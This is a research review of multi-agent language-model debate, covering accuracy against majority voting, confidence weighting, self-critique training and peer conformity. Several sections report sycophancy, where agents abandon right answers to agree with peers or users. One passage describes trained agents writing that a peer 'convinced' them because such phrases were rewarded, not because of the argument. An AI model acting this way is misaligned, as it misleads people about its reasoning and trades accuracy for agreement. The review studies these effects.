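Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds of debate and described the results as essentially flat. Many were flat, such as those for Qwen2.5-7B, which stayed at about 80% on medical exam questions and went from 79.0% to 78.7% on HellaSwag. But its accuracy on formal logic fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.4% to 72.9%.

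These figures also start at round 1, when Qwen's agents averaged 54.0% in arithmetic. Single replies without debate averaged 81.4% on the same test. If the two averages are comparable, most of the loss in accuracy happened before the tracking began.

Even if debate left average accuracy unchanged, that would be weak evidence for the theorem. Debate might reliably raise accuracy on questions that most agents get right and lower it on questions that most get wrong, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

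Debate can also change scores without changing the agents' underlying answers. When Choi and colleagues scored GSM8K using Du and colleagues' method of extracting answers from replies, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they instead told agents to end every reply with the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The older method apparently missed many correct answers, but fewer after a debate. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from making answers easier to extract.

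### What a count leaves out

The model represents agents' answers but not their arguments. In the arithmetic problem that opened this report, agent B's correct working and agent C's miscalculation would each add one to a count. The theorem therefore shows that agents gain nothing on average if they treat their peers' answers as equal votes and adjust their beliefs in proportion. It can't show that agents are unable to learn from each other's reasoning, because it assumes they ignore that reasoning.

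Even a plain count of answers can help an individual agent if it adopts the most common one. With five first answers, the agent would be right 68.3% of the time, up from 60%. That only matches the vote's accuracy, which is consistent with the variants Choi and colleagues tried, where agents kept or copied the majority's answer and scored slightly below the early vote. To beat the vote, agents need information that a count of answers doesn't contain.

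### Weighting answers by confidence

Agents' confidence could supply some of that information. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model of debate so that each agent gives a confidence between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and its peers add that number, rather than 1, to the answer's count. If agents tend to be more confident when they are right, belief in the right answer rises on average.

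Suppose an agent has counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It reads one peer, which is right with probability 0.6. Suppose also that a right answer from the peer adds 1.5 to the first count and a wrong answer adds 1 to the second. A right answer then raises the agent's belief to 4.5/6.5, or 0.692, and a wrong answer lowers it to 3/6, or 0.5. The expected belief is 0.6 × 0.692 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 0.615.

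The gain disappears if confidence is unrelated to correctness. If the peer's answer has the same weight w whether it is right or wrong, the expected belief in the correct answer is (3 + 0.6w)/(5 + w), which equals 0.6 for any w. If wrong answers have weight 1.5 and right ones have weight 1, the expected belief falls to 0.585.

The proof by Zhu and colleagues loosely treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, which matters in contrived cases. In one such case, right answers carry a weight of 1 half the time and almost 0 otherwise, while wrong answers always carry 0.49. Right answers then have slightly more weight on average, yet the expected belief in the example falls from 0.600 to 0.599. The result holds under the stricter condition that, for any given level of confidence, right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed it.

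Overconfident agents can still help their peers if they are more confident when they are right. An agent that states 9 out of 10 when it is right and 8 when it is wrong gives its peers a useful signal, while one that always states 9 does not. The models that Zhu and colleagues studied gave weak signals before training. On a set of hard questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one about 58% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Zhu and colleagues raised this to 75% with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded replies more likely. They rewarded high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, then trained the models to revise their answers after reading other agents' answers and confidence.

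After this training, Qwen's debates beat a majority vote on every test and Llama3.1-8B's did so on all but one, usually by less than two points. The vote appears to come from the untrained models, so the training could explain part of the lead. Models that Zhu and colleagues trained to choose among answers without a reward for confidence are a better comparison. When both kinds of debate started from deliberately varied answers, the version with confidence scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons, though often only slightly.

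During training, the agents learned to skip the discussion and output only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". So when a trained agent writes that a peer has convinced it, the reason may be this reward rather than the peer's argument.

#### Starting from more varied answers

Zhu and colleagues obtained the varied starting answers by generating ten replies and selecting five with as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five starting answers from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

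Their proof that varied answers improve debate assumes that having more distinct answers never lowers the chance of success, but in the counting model it can. If eight of the ten replies are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the selection keeps both wrong replies and only three of the right ones, so the share of right answers that agents read drops from 80% to 60%. Without the confidence training, debates that started from varied answers beat the vote on most tests but scored about two points below it on the full MMLU exam with both models.

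### When one reply can outweigh several

Another theory gives replies different weights according to what they contain. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats debate as inference about a hidden concept, roughly the correct understanding of the problem. Each agent uses the replies as evidence. For each possible concept, it estimates how probable each reply would be under that concept and multiplies these probabilities together. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents this theory alongside the one by Choi and colleagues.

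The concert problem from the first section illustrates this, with invented numbers. The correct reading is that 48 is 1.2 times the true attendance, and the wrong one is that the true attendance is 48 minus 20%. Suppose an agent initially considers both readings equally likely. One peer writes out the equation 1.2 × x = 48, which is nine times as probable under the correct reading. Two others reply 38.4 with little explanation, and each reply is twice as probable under the wrong reading. The combined odds are 9 to 4 in favour of the correct reading, a probability of 69%, although a vote among the three peers would have picked the wrong answer.

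Hu, Tan and colleagues call a reply like the equation a correct seed, meaning a first answer that fits the true concept better than it fits any other. They prove that agents are more likely to be right in the next round if a correct seed is present than if none is. They also prove that, under some further conditions, the debate's final answer is right more often than a vote over the first answers.

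To produce this gain, the group needs a right answer, and the other agents must give it more influence than the wrong ones, for example because they can check its working. Among five independent agents that are each right with probability 0.6, at least one is right 99% of the time, yet the average belief in the counting model does not rise. In the actual transcript of the concert problem, one agent wrote the correct equation in the first round, but both agents still ended up at 38.

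Yoa and colleagues conclude that debate should be used selectively. In their system, a leading agent answers alone and consults a peer only if the probabilities it gave its answer's tokens suggest uncertainty. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% with this system and 86.4% with a vote over seven replies. The difference is only four problems, so the clearer benefit is that the system used about a fifth as many tokens. Their proof that consulting peers raises accuracy does not settle the question, because it assumes that peers often supply a correct seed and that the leader benefits from it.

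### Training agents to judge what they read

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the counting model by letting agents judge their peers' replies. After reading the replies, an agent adds further counts based on its own assessment of them, which Liu and colleagues call its private critique. The agent's expected belief in the right answer rises if the critique favours that answer more strongly than its current belief does.

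For example, suppose an agent with counts (3, 2) reads the answers of four peers, each right with probability 0.6, and its critique adds one more count, of which 0.8 goes to the right answer on average. The agent's expected belief in the right answer becomes (3 + 2.4 + 0.8)/(5 + 4 + 1) = 0.62. If 0.6 of the extra count goes to the right answer, the expected belief stays at 0.6, and if 0.4 does, it falls to 0.58.

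The gain shrinks from round to round because the agent's counts keep growing. If the critique keeps the same advantage of 0.2 over the agent's current belief, the expected belief rises by 0.020 in the first round, 0.013 in the second and 0.010 in the third. Meanwhile, the agents read more and more similar texts, so their mistakes become more alike. Liu and colleagues describe this effect with an effective number of voters, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. When ρ is 0.5, five agents count as 1.7 independent ones in their bound on the vote's error, and a hundred count as just under two. Together, the shrinking gain and the increasingly similar mistakes could explain why accuracy sometimes rises in the first rounds of a debate and then falls.

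The theory doesn't establish that training can produce a useful critique, so Liu and colleagues tested whether it can. They had a model solve each mathematics problem several times, showed it two of its own solutions and asked for a final answer. In one version, one solution reached the model's most common answer and the other reached its second most common. The two appeared in random order so that the model couldn't learn to favour a position. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, both in the first attempts and after the model had read the pair. The comparison models had the same kind of training without the pairs.

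Five copies of each model then took four mathematics tests, with one round of debate. The table shows their average accuracy, in percent, for a vote on the first answers and for a vote after the debate.

| Model | Ordinary training, before debate | Ordinary training, after debate | Self-debate training, before debate | Self-debate training, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
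| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

With self-debate training, the 8B model gained 4.9 points from debate, while its counterpart with ordinary training lost 0.6. The training also improved the first answers, so debate does not account for all of the higher final score.

The average makes the gain look broader than it is, because it gives the largest test, with 500 problems, the same weight as two tests with 30 problems each. On the largest test, debate raised the 8B model's score by only 0.2 points and lowered the 4B model's score by 1.1 points. The gains came mainly from the smaller, mostly harder tests, although averaging over five runs makes them less likely to be due to chance.

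The debate also used ten replies per question, while the vote used only five. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, a vote over 32 independent replies from the same 8B model scored 43.4%, compared with 37.9% for the debate. Liu and colleagues don't compare debate with a vote over ten replies or with a second attempt made alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

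Liu and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, so the models may have learned either to check a solution's steps or to recognise surface features that correct solutions tend to share. Either would count as a useful critique in the theory, but a wrong solution with those features could mislead a model that relies on them.

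## How many changes of answer are caused by the other agents?

An agent may change its answer during a debate for reasons unrelated to its peers. Models change some of their answers, both right and wrong, when asked to reconsider. Hao and colleagues measured how often this happens with their three prompts, which show an agent nothing from its peers, their answers, or their answers with reasoning.

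### One first answer, three conditions

The main experiment used five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. All five copies received the same prompt at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable next token, but they still disagreed on 1,040 questions. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the smaller gpt-4o-mini also produced distinct texts in about 24% of identical calls at temperature 0. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) points to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic as a cause of such variation, since they can change one token and so alter everything after it.

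Only the 1,040 disputed questions went on to a second round, which gives 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Agents changed their answer in 37.0% of the pairs when they saw no peers, in 46.9% when they saw the peers' answers, and in 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Since each pair went through all three conditions from the same first answer, Hao and colleagues could sort the pairs by how much the agent had to see before it changed:

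| What the agent did | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Changed its answer with no peers | 1,923 |
| Kept it alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing answers only | 960 |
| Kept it in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 487 |
| Kept it alone, but changed in some other way | 143 |
| Kept it in all three conditions | 1,687 |

The 960 pairs are cases of conformity in the narrow sense. They make up 29.3% of the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer when asked alone.

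### How much credit the peers deserve

In the answers-only condition, agents changed 2,436 answers. Only 960 of these changes (39%) came from agents that kept their answer in the no-peer control but adopted a peer's answer when shown it. Of the other 1,476, at least 1,333 came from agents that also changed their answer in the control, where they saw nothing new. Without that control, a researcher would attribute all 2,436 changes to the peers.

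The figure of 960 is still an estimate, because Hao and colleagues judge an agent's stability from a single no-peer call. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of changing its answer whenever it is asked to reconsider, whatever else is in the prompt. In 21% of cases (0.7 × 0.3), it will keep its answer in the no-peer call and change it in the answers-only call. If the new answer happens to match a peer's, this counts as conformity even though the peers had no influence. A second no-peer call for each pair would show how often stable agents change by chance.

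The strict count can also underestimate the other agents' influence. It leaves out agents that would have changed their answer anyway, even if they took their new answer from a peer. Peers can also keep an agent from changing its answer. At least 447 agents that changed their answer when alone kept it when they saw the others' answers.

Subtracting the number of changes without peers from the number in the answers-only condition gives a lower estimate of 513. But subtraction can hide peer influence altogether. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1% of its answers on disputed MMLU-Pro questions when asked alone and only 47.8% when it was shown its peers' answers. Subtraction therefore gives a negative estimate of the changes its peers caused, even though 169 of its stable agents adopted a peer's answer. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers may have narrowed the range of answers an unstable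 model chooses from.

An experiment that changed only the peers' answers gives better evidence that peers matter. Hao and colleagues picked 250 questions and, for each, one agent that had started with a wrong answer and kept it when asked alone. They asked each agent again in four separate calls, with the same first answer but different sets of invented peer answers. The first set contained no correct answers, and each later set contained more support for the correct one. The agents' accuracy rose at every step. Chance changes would affect all four calls alike, so the peers' answers must have caused the increase.

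When the agents are copies of one model, some of what looks like a lone agent giving in to a majority may be a return to the model's usual answer. An agent that disagrees with four copies of itself has probably given an answer its model rarely gives, and it may return to the usual one under almost any pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, saw this in tests with a user in place of peers. They replayed a conversation with and without a line of pushback from the user. When the conversation contained a model's less usual verdict on a moral question and the user stated the opposite opinion, nine of ten models returned to their usual verdict more often than they did without the pushback, by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points. The content of the pushback made little difference.

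### The no-peer rate depends on the request

Hao and colleagues also varied the wording of the no-peer request. They collected three first answers from GPT-4o to each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, 594 in all. One prompt asked the model to "answer this question again" and the other to "reconsider this question". Both prompts included its earlier answer but not its reasoning. The model changed 8.8% of its answers under the first prompt and 16.7% under the second, a difference of 7.9 points with a margin of error of less than four points.

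A request to reconsider may suggest to the model that something is wrong. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports many more changes from right to wrong under a biased, more leading prompt than under an unbiased one.

These rates are well below GPT-4o's 39.2% on GPQA in the three-condition experiment, mainly because the 39.2% covers only disputed questions, where the model's answers are least stable. Similarly, the 37% on MMLU-Pro covers one request on the roughly one-fifth of questions where GPT-4o's copies had already disagreed, so it isn't the general rate at which the model changes its answers.

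Whether a model can see its earlier answer also affects how often it changes that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then asked for a final answer without offering any advice. The model never changed its answer when the prompt displayed it, but often did when the prompt replaced it with "xx". When the prompt included an opposite answer attributed to another model, Gemma switched 39.2% of the time with its own answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden.

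In tests without any pushback, Huang and Zhang found that models were less likely to drop an unusual verdict when it came with a written rationale. Hao and colleagues' prompts showed only the agent's earlier answer, while in an ordinary debate the agent's full first reply usually stays in its history. Agents in their no-peer condition may therefore have changed their answers more often than they would have without peers in an ordinary debate. The comparison between the three conditions is more reliable than any single rate because all three prompts end with the same request.

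### Which changes were improvements

A change caused by peers may or may not improve the answer, so the next table sorts the changes by direction. The figures in its first row are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and the number of stable agents.

| Source of the change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | about 450 | about 730 | about 740 |
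| Peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning only | 166 | 146 | 175 |

When agents reconsidered alone, their individual accuracy on the disputed questions rose from 36.9% to 42.2%. GPT-4o wasn't good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, since it abandoned about 24% of the right ones and corrected about 22% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rose because nearly two-thirds of the first answers were wrong, which left more to correct than to spoil. On a test where most first answers were right, the same rates would lower accuracy. The gain therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), where earlier models were more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one.

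*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how a user can fail to notice that a model may drop right answers when asked to think again. If users already know the answer and ask the model to reconsider only when it is wrong, they will see it correct wrong answers but never see it drop a right one.

The 960 cases of conformity were slightly more often beneficial than harmful. The first version of the paper by Hao and colleagues claimed the opposite, reporting that 63.6% of the changes were from right to wrong. That figure fits the current counts only if the 316 changes from one wrong answer to another also count as harmful. Those changes leave the answer wrong, but they don't reduce accuracy. Beneficial changes were also at least as common as harmful ones across two other models and three other sets of questions, though most of those samples are too small to rule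 out an even split.

#### Whether a right answer was there to adopt

An agent can only adopt a right answer if one of its peers has given it. Of the 1,811 agents that started wrong and stayed wrong when asked again alone, 49.2% had no correct peer and only 11.3% had a majority of correct peers. Seeing peers' answers corrected 19% of these agents overall, and 38% of those with at least one correct peer. Of the agents that started right and stayed right when asked again alone, 20% moved to a wrong answer after seeing their peers' answers.

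Whether an agent adopted a peer's answer depended heavily on how many peers shared its first answer. The table gives the percentage of stable agents that adopted a peer's answer. Every wrong agent in the table had at least one correct peer.

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Right to wrong, answers only | Right to wrong, with reasoning | Wrong to right, answers only | Wrong to right, with reasoning |
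|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 | 95.9 | 60.1 | 75.8 |
| 1 | 41.6 | 61.3 | 47.9 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 24.9 | 34.0 | 43.5 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 18.9 | 14.8 |

When only one agent had the right answer, it gave that answer up in 94 of 98 cases after reading its peers' reasoning. But if right and wrong agents had received the same mix of support from their peers, about 24% of the right ones and 33% of the wrong ones would have switched after seeing their peers' answers, and about 32% and 40% after reading their peers' reasoning. GPT-4o therefore showed a slight ability to tell which answers were worth adopting.

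Over all stable agents, the full-reasoning condition produced 445 beneficial adoptions and 380 harmful ones, a slightly larger surplus of beneficial adoptions than answers alone produced. Among the 487 changes that occurred only with reasoning, more replaced a right answer with a wrong one (166) than corrected a wrong one (146). But this group leaves out every agent that had already switched on seeing the answers alone, including any that the arguments then persuaded to keep their original answer.

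These counts still don't isolate the effect of the arguments, because reasoning also makes the prompt longer.

### Better individual answers, the same vote

After reading their peers' reasoning, individual agents were right 45.9% of the time on the disputed questions, 3.7 points more often than after reconsidering alone, which amounts to about 190 more right answers. Stable agents that adopted a peer's answer account for a net 65 of these. Much of the rest probably came from agents that would have changed their answer anyway but chose better after reading their peers' replies, a benefit that is left out when only conformity is counted.

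Reading their peers' reasoning did not make the agents' final vote more accurate. Over all 4,900 questions, a vote on the first answers was right 76.2% of the time. A vote after a second round was right 77.35% of the time, whether the agents had read their peers' reasoning or had worked alone. They used 57% more tokens when they read it.

Suppose three of five agents have the right answer and the other two adopt it. The majority vote was already right, so it doesn't change. On another question, three agents are right until one switches to a wrong answer, which makes the vote wrong. Across the two questions, there is one more right answer but one fewer right vote. In the experiment, compared with agents reconsidering alone, debate made the vote right on as many questions as it made it wrong.

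This comparison covers only copies of GPT-4o answering multiple-choice questions with a single round of exchange. It doesn't show whether errors would grow or shrink over several rounds, or how agents treat one another's views on a question with no answer key. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also behaved differently from GPT-4o. Its copies disagreed on just 141 of the 4,900 questions, and it changed only 11.9% of its answers on disputed questions when asked alone.

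The newer models that Huang and Zhang tested with a disagreeing user vary even more. When the user stated an opposing opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its moral verdicts 38.1 points more often than in the control, while Claude Opus 5 showed no change. On arithmetic questions, where it is clear whether a change improves the answer, the same kind of pressure led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to drop far more wrong answers than right ones, often after redoing the calculation, but Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers more readily than wrong ones.

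### One wrong answer, presented in four ways

Real peer replies differ in many ways at once, so Hao and colleagues also wrote the peer's message themselves. They assembled 500 cases in which the prompt presented the correct answer as the agent's own earlier one, and a single peer offered a particular wrong answer. The peer's message took one of four forms:

- the bare answer;
- the answer with an assertion that it was correct;
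- the answer with generic text, for example that the option fits the overall context of the question and that there is no clear reason to exclude it;
- the answer with a wrong argument about the question itself, such as one that reasons from a patient's tender sinuses and fluid behind the eardrum to an immune disorder.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

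| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Assertion | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Generic text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Specific wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

Only GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer more often after generic text than after the bare assertion, so the models do not seem to simply follow whatever looks like reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it 12 points less often after generic text, perhaps because the text gave it no reason to switch, and Qwen3-Plus showed no clear difference. All three models adopted the wrong answer more often after the specific wrong argument than after generic text, by 8.8, 25.4 and 18.0 points.

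The messages also differ in length, with the generic text about 130 tokens longer than the assertion and the specific argument about 100 tokens longer than the generic text. Length alone is unlikely to explain the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which adopted fewer wrong answers with the generic text than with the shorter assertion. But the specific arguments may also be better written or sound more expert, and the experiment can't separate these qualities from their content. A fairer test would use filler of equal length, as Qian does.

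The high adoption rates don't apply to ordinary debates because Hao and colleagues chose the cases from questions on which GPT-4o had already moved from right to wrong after reading its peers' reasoning. The "earlier answer" in the prompt was also often one GPT-4o had not actually given. Its first answer was correct in only 253 of the 500 cases, and in 193 of the others it was the same answer the peer now offered. When GPT-4o "adopts" that answer, it may just be solving the problem the way it did before.

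GPT-4o seems much less likely to change its answer in a broader sample. Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases in which both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had answered correctly, and showed each model three anonymous peers supporting a wrong answer and one supporting the right one. GPT-4o adopted the majority's wrong answer in 4.1% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 1.4%.

An earlier result on empty reasoning also weakened when Hao and colleagues repeated it. They had selected 145 cases in which GPT-4o kept the correct answer both alone and after seeing a peer's bare answer. Generic text then led it to the wrong answer in 29.7% of them, which suggested that text could sway a resistant agent just by looking like an argument. But when they reran the same cases with somewhat different prompts, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 45.5% of the time after the bare answer alone, so it had not been reliably resistant to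 begin with. In the new run, generic text raised that rate by only 2.1 points, well within chance, while the specific wrong argument raised it by another 22.1 points.

### Trying to stop only the harmful changes

If designers could predict which agents were about to abandon a right answer, they could warn only those agents. Hao and colleagues wrote such a warning, which tells the agent not to change its answer merely because others chose differently, and to change only if it can name a concrete reason why its first answer was wrong and the alternative is better.

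The warning worked when they used the answer key to choose which agents received it. From the agents that started with the right answer and kept it when asked alone, they picked the 294 at highest predicted risk. The warning reduced harmful changes in this group from 52.7% to 39.1% and raised accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%. It could hardly do harm in this test, because no agent in the group had a wrong answer to correct.

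Nobody knows which agents are right during a real debate, so Hao and colleagues built a second predictor from information available after the first round, such as how many peers shared the agent's answer, how the other answers split and the probability the model assigned to its own answer. Given one agent that would adopt a peer's answer and one that would not, the predictor ranked the adopter higher 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For harmful adoptions, the figure fell to 66%. The features mostly measure how much pressure an agent is under, and that pressure can come from peers who are right.

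The 20% of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer received the warning. In this group, harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial ones by 2.1 and moves between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, a change well within what chance could produce. The warning made agents less willing to change their answers in general, so the lost corrections roughly offset the avoided errors.

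Training may work better than a warning. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose which peers to consult and how to respond to them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, agents with a right answer switched to a wrong majority's answer 18.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% in an ordinary debate. Agents with a wrong answer switched to a right majority's answer 86.7% of the time, up from 79.3%, and accuracy rose from 68.8% to 80.8%. The method also reduced harmful changes and increased beneficial ones on three other tests, although accuracy on GSM8K rose by only half a point. The switching rates count every move to the majority's answer, including moves an agent might have made on its own. Training may also have made the model better at answering the questions themselves, which could explain some of the gain in accuracy.

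## Can a persuasive wrong argument make an agent give up a right answer?

A wrong argument can make an agent give up a right answer, as happened when Hao and colleagues wrote the messages of a single invented peer. In an actual debate, the agent also sees how many peers agree, how sure they sound and how much they have written, and it may tend to agree with whoever it talks to. Few experiments change only one of these factors at a time.

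### Strong and weak models in the same team

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Alone, these models answered 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% of MMLU questions correctly. Each team voted on its first answers, exchanged reasoning for two rounds and voted again. The teams answered questions from MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each test had 100 questions and five runs.

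The table gives the percentage of right votes before and after the debate for six of the ten teams.

| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 1 of each model | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
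| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Debate lowered the scores of all ten teams on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. Many of these changes are smaller than the margins of error, but some are not. After debating, the team of one Llama and two Mistral agents did worse on MMLU than Mistral does alone. A team of three Mistral agents fell to 24.4%, about the score expected from guessing among four options.

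Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to drop a right answer when no peer shared it. Wynn and colleagues take this as a sign of social influence, but they ran no control without peers, so their counts include changes that agents would have made anyway. They also didn't set how many peers agreed with an agent. A question that both peers get wrong is probably hard, and an agent may be less sure of its answer to a hard question whatever its peers answer.

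They then tried to give agents a stronger incentive to be right. Small payments for correct answers make people's answers to political questions less partisan, so the new prompts promised each agent a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told it to maximise the total. Agents dropped right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The instruction might have helped if agents were giving in to be agreeable, but not if they couldn't tell which argument was sound. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because a promise in a prompt is not a real payment and may not override a habit that a model acquired in training.

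### Agreeing in order to please

Sycophancy usually means a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) extend the term to debates, calling an agent sycophantic if it agrees excessively with another agent and puts harmony above its task. They ran five-round debates between copies of Qwen3-32B, copies of Llama 3.3 70B, and mixtures of the two.

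Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. Among questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right, it is the share on which the agents did not all end up right. On CommonsenseQA, the rate was 81.7% for two Qwen agents and 86.4% for two Llama agents. With three agents, it fell to 43.4% and 49.4%. The rate also counts debates in which the agents kept disagreeing, so it overstates how often agents gave up right answers.

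Yao and colleagues suggest that a third agent makes a group more resistant to sycophancy. A simpler explanation is that groups of two and three start from different splits. Two agents that disagree are split one against one. Suppose instead that there are three agents, each right 85% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree and at least one is right, two are right in about 85% of cases. In those cases, a wrong agent that follows the majority switches to the right answer, so conformity alone would lower the collapse rate.

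GPT-5 mini read the exchanges and scored each agent's sycophancy from 0 to 100, based on how far it echoed its peers. Across the CommonsenseQA debates, this score correlated strongly with the rate at which right answers disappeared during a disagreement (0.902, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But the scoring prompt told GPT-5 mini to look for agents that had changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning. An agent that swaps its right answer for a peer's wrong one has already changed its response to match others, so some of the correlation comes from how the score is defined. The score also can't show why an agent agreed, because one that wants to avoid conflict may write much the same reply as one convinced by a bad argument.

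The persona experiments are better evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the agents' agreeableness. They wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even at the expense of accuracy, and tried them in every combination. Two Qwen agents scored 83.6% on CommonsenseQA without these prompts, 83.9% with the best combination, and 82.0% with the worst, in which both were peacemakers. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%. Telling the agents to please each other therefore lowered accuracy somewhat, but discouraging this barely raised it. If eagerness to please were the main reason these debates lost accuracy, removing it should have helped more, unless the prompts failed to remove it.

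Pairs of one Qwen and one Llama agent scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without a persona. They did best when both were troublemakers, which doesn't fit well with Yao and colleagues' general advice to combine the two types. The best score was the highest of 81 combinations on the same questions, so it is probably partly due to luck.

### Numbers, confidence, length and content

The number of peers has had the cleanest test, in the experiment where Hao and colleagues changed only the answers of invented peers.

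For the other three causes, Kim and Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) provides the most detailed comparison. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and selected those on which two models disagreed. They then challenged one model with the other's answer, presented as if it came from a user. One question asked which fallacy a sarcastic reply such as "Yeah, right" commits. Llama 4 Maverick chose "appeal to indignation", and the challenge, based on DeepSeek-V3's answer, made a case for "horse laugh", which means dismissing an argument by ridicule. About half of the models' first answers were right, and whenever one was wrong, the challenge contained the right answer.

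The table shows the average percentage of cases in which a model switched to the other answer. In the first row, the model saw both answers side by side and picked the one it judged more accurate. In the other rows, the challenge came as a follow-up message.

| How the other answer arrived | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the model's own | 31.1 | 55.7 |
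| Answer only, with a neutral request to assess it | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| Half of the reasoning | 34.3 | 51.9 |
| Full reasoning | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5 | 64.5 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7 | 92.9 |

The last two messages come closest to varying stated confidence alone. Both are short, name the same answer and give no reason, yet models gave up far more right answers after the assertive one than after the tentative one. GPT-4.1 gave up 10.2% of its right answers after the tentative message and 46.6% after the assertive one. Llama 3.3 70B barely changed, since it gave up 88.9% even after the tentative message. The comparison isn't perfect, because the tentative message also includes a question, and models could read the assertive one as an instruction from a user. A peer may have less authority than a user. When Hao and colleagues added an assertion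 to a peer's bare answer, it made no difference to GPT-4o.

The effects of length and content are harder to separate. Adding the full reasoning to an answer raised the share of right answers that models gave up by 28.8 points and the share of wrong answers they corrected by 34.7 points. Wrong reasoning was almost as effective as right reasoning, but adding either also made the text much longer. Cutting the reasoning in half doesn't separate the two effects, because it removes content along with length, and the prompt also told the model that parts were missing.

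Kim and Khashabi examined content separately in 319 cases, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the challenge and the model's original reasoning on a 25-point scale. On average, successful challenges scored 0.9 points higher than the original reasoning, and failed ones scored 2.6 points lower. Better arguments therefore tend to win, although Gemini may itself have scored arguments higher for being longer.

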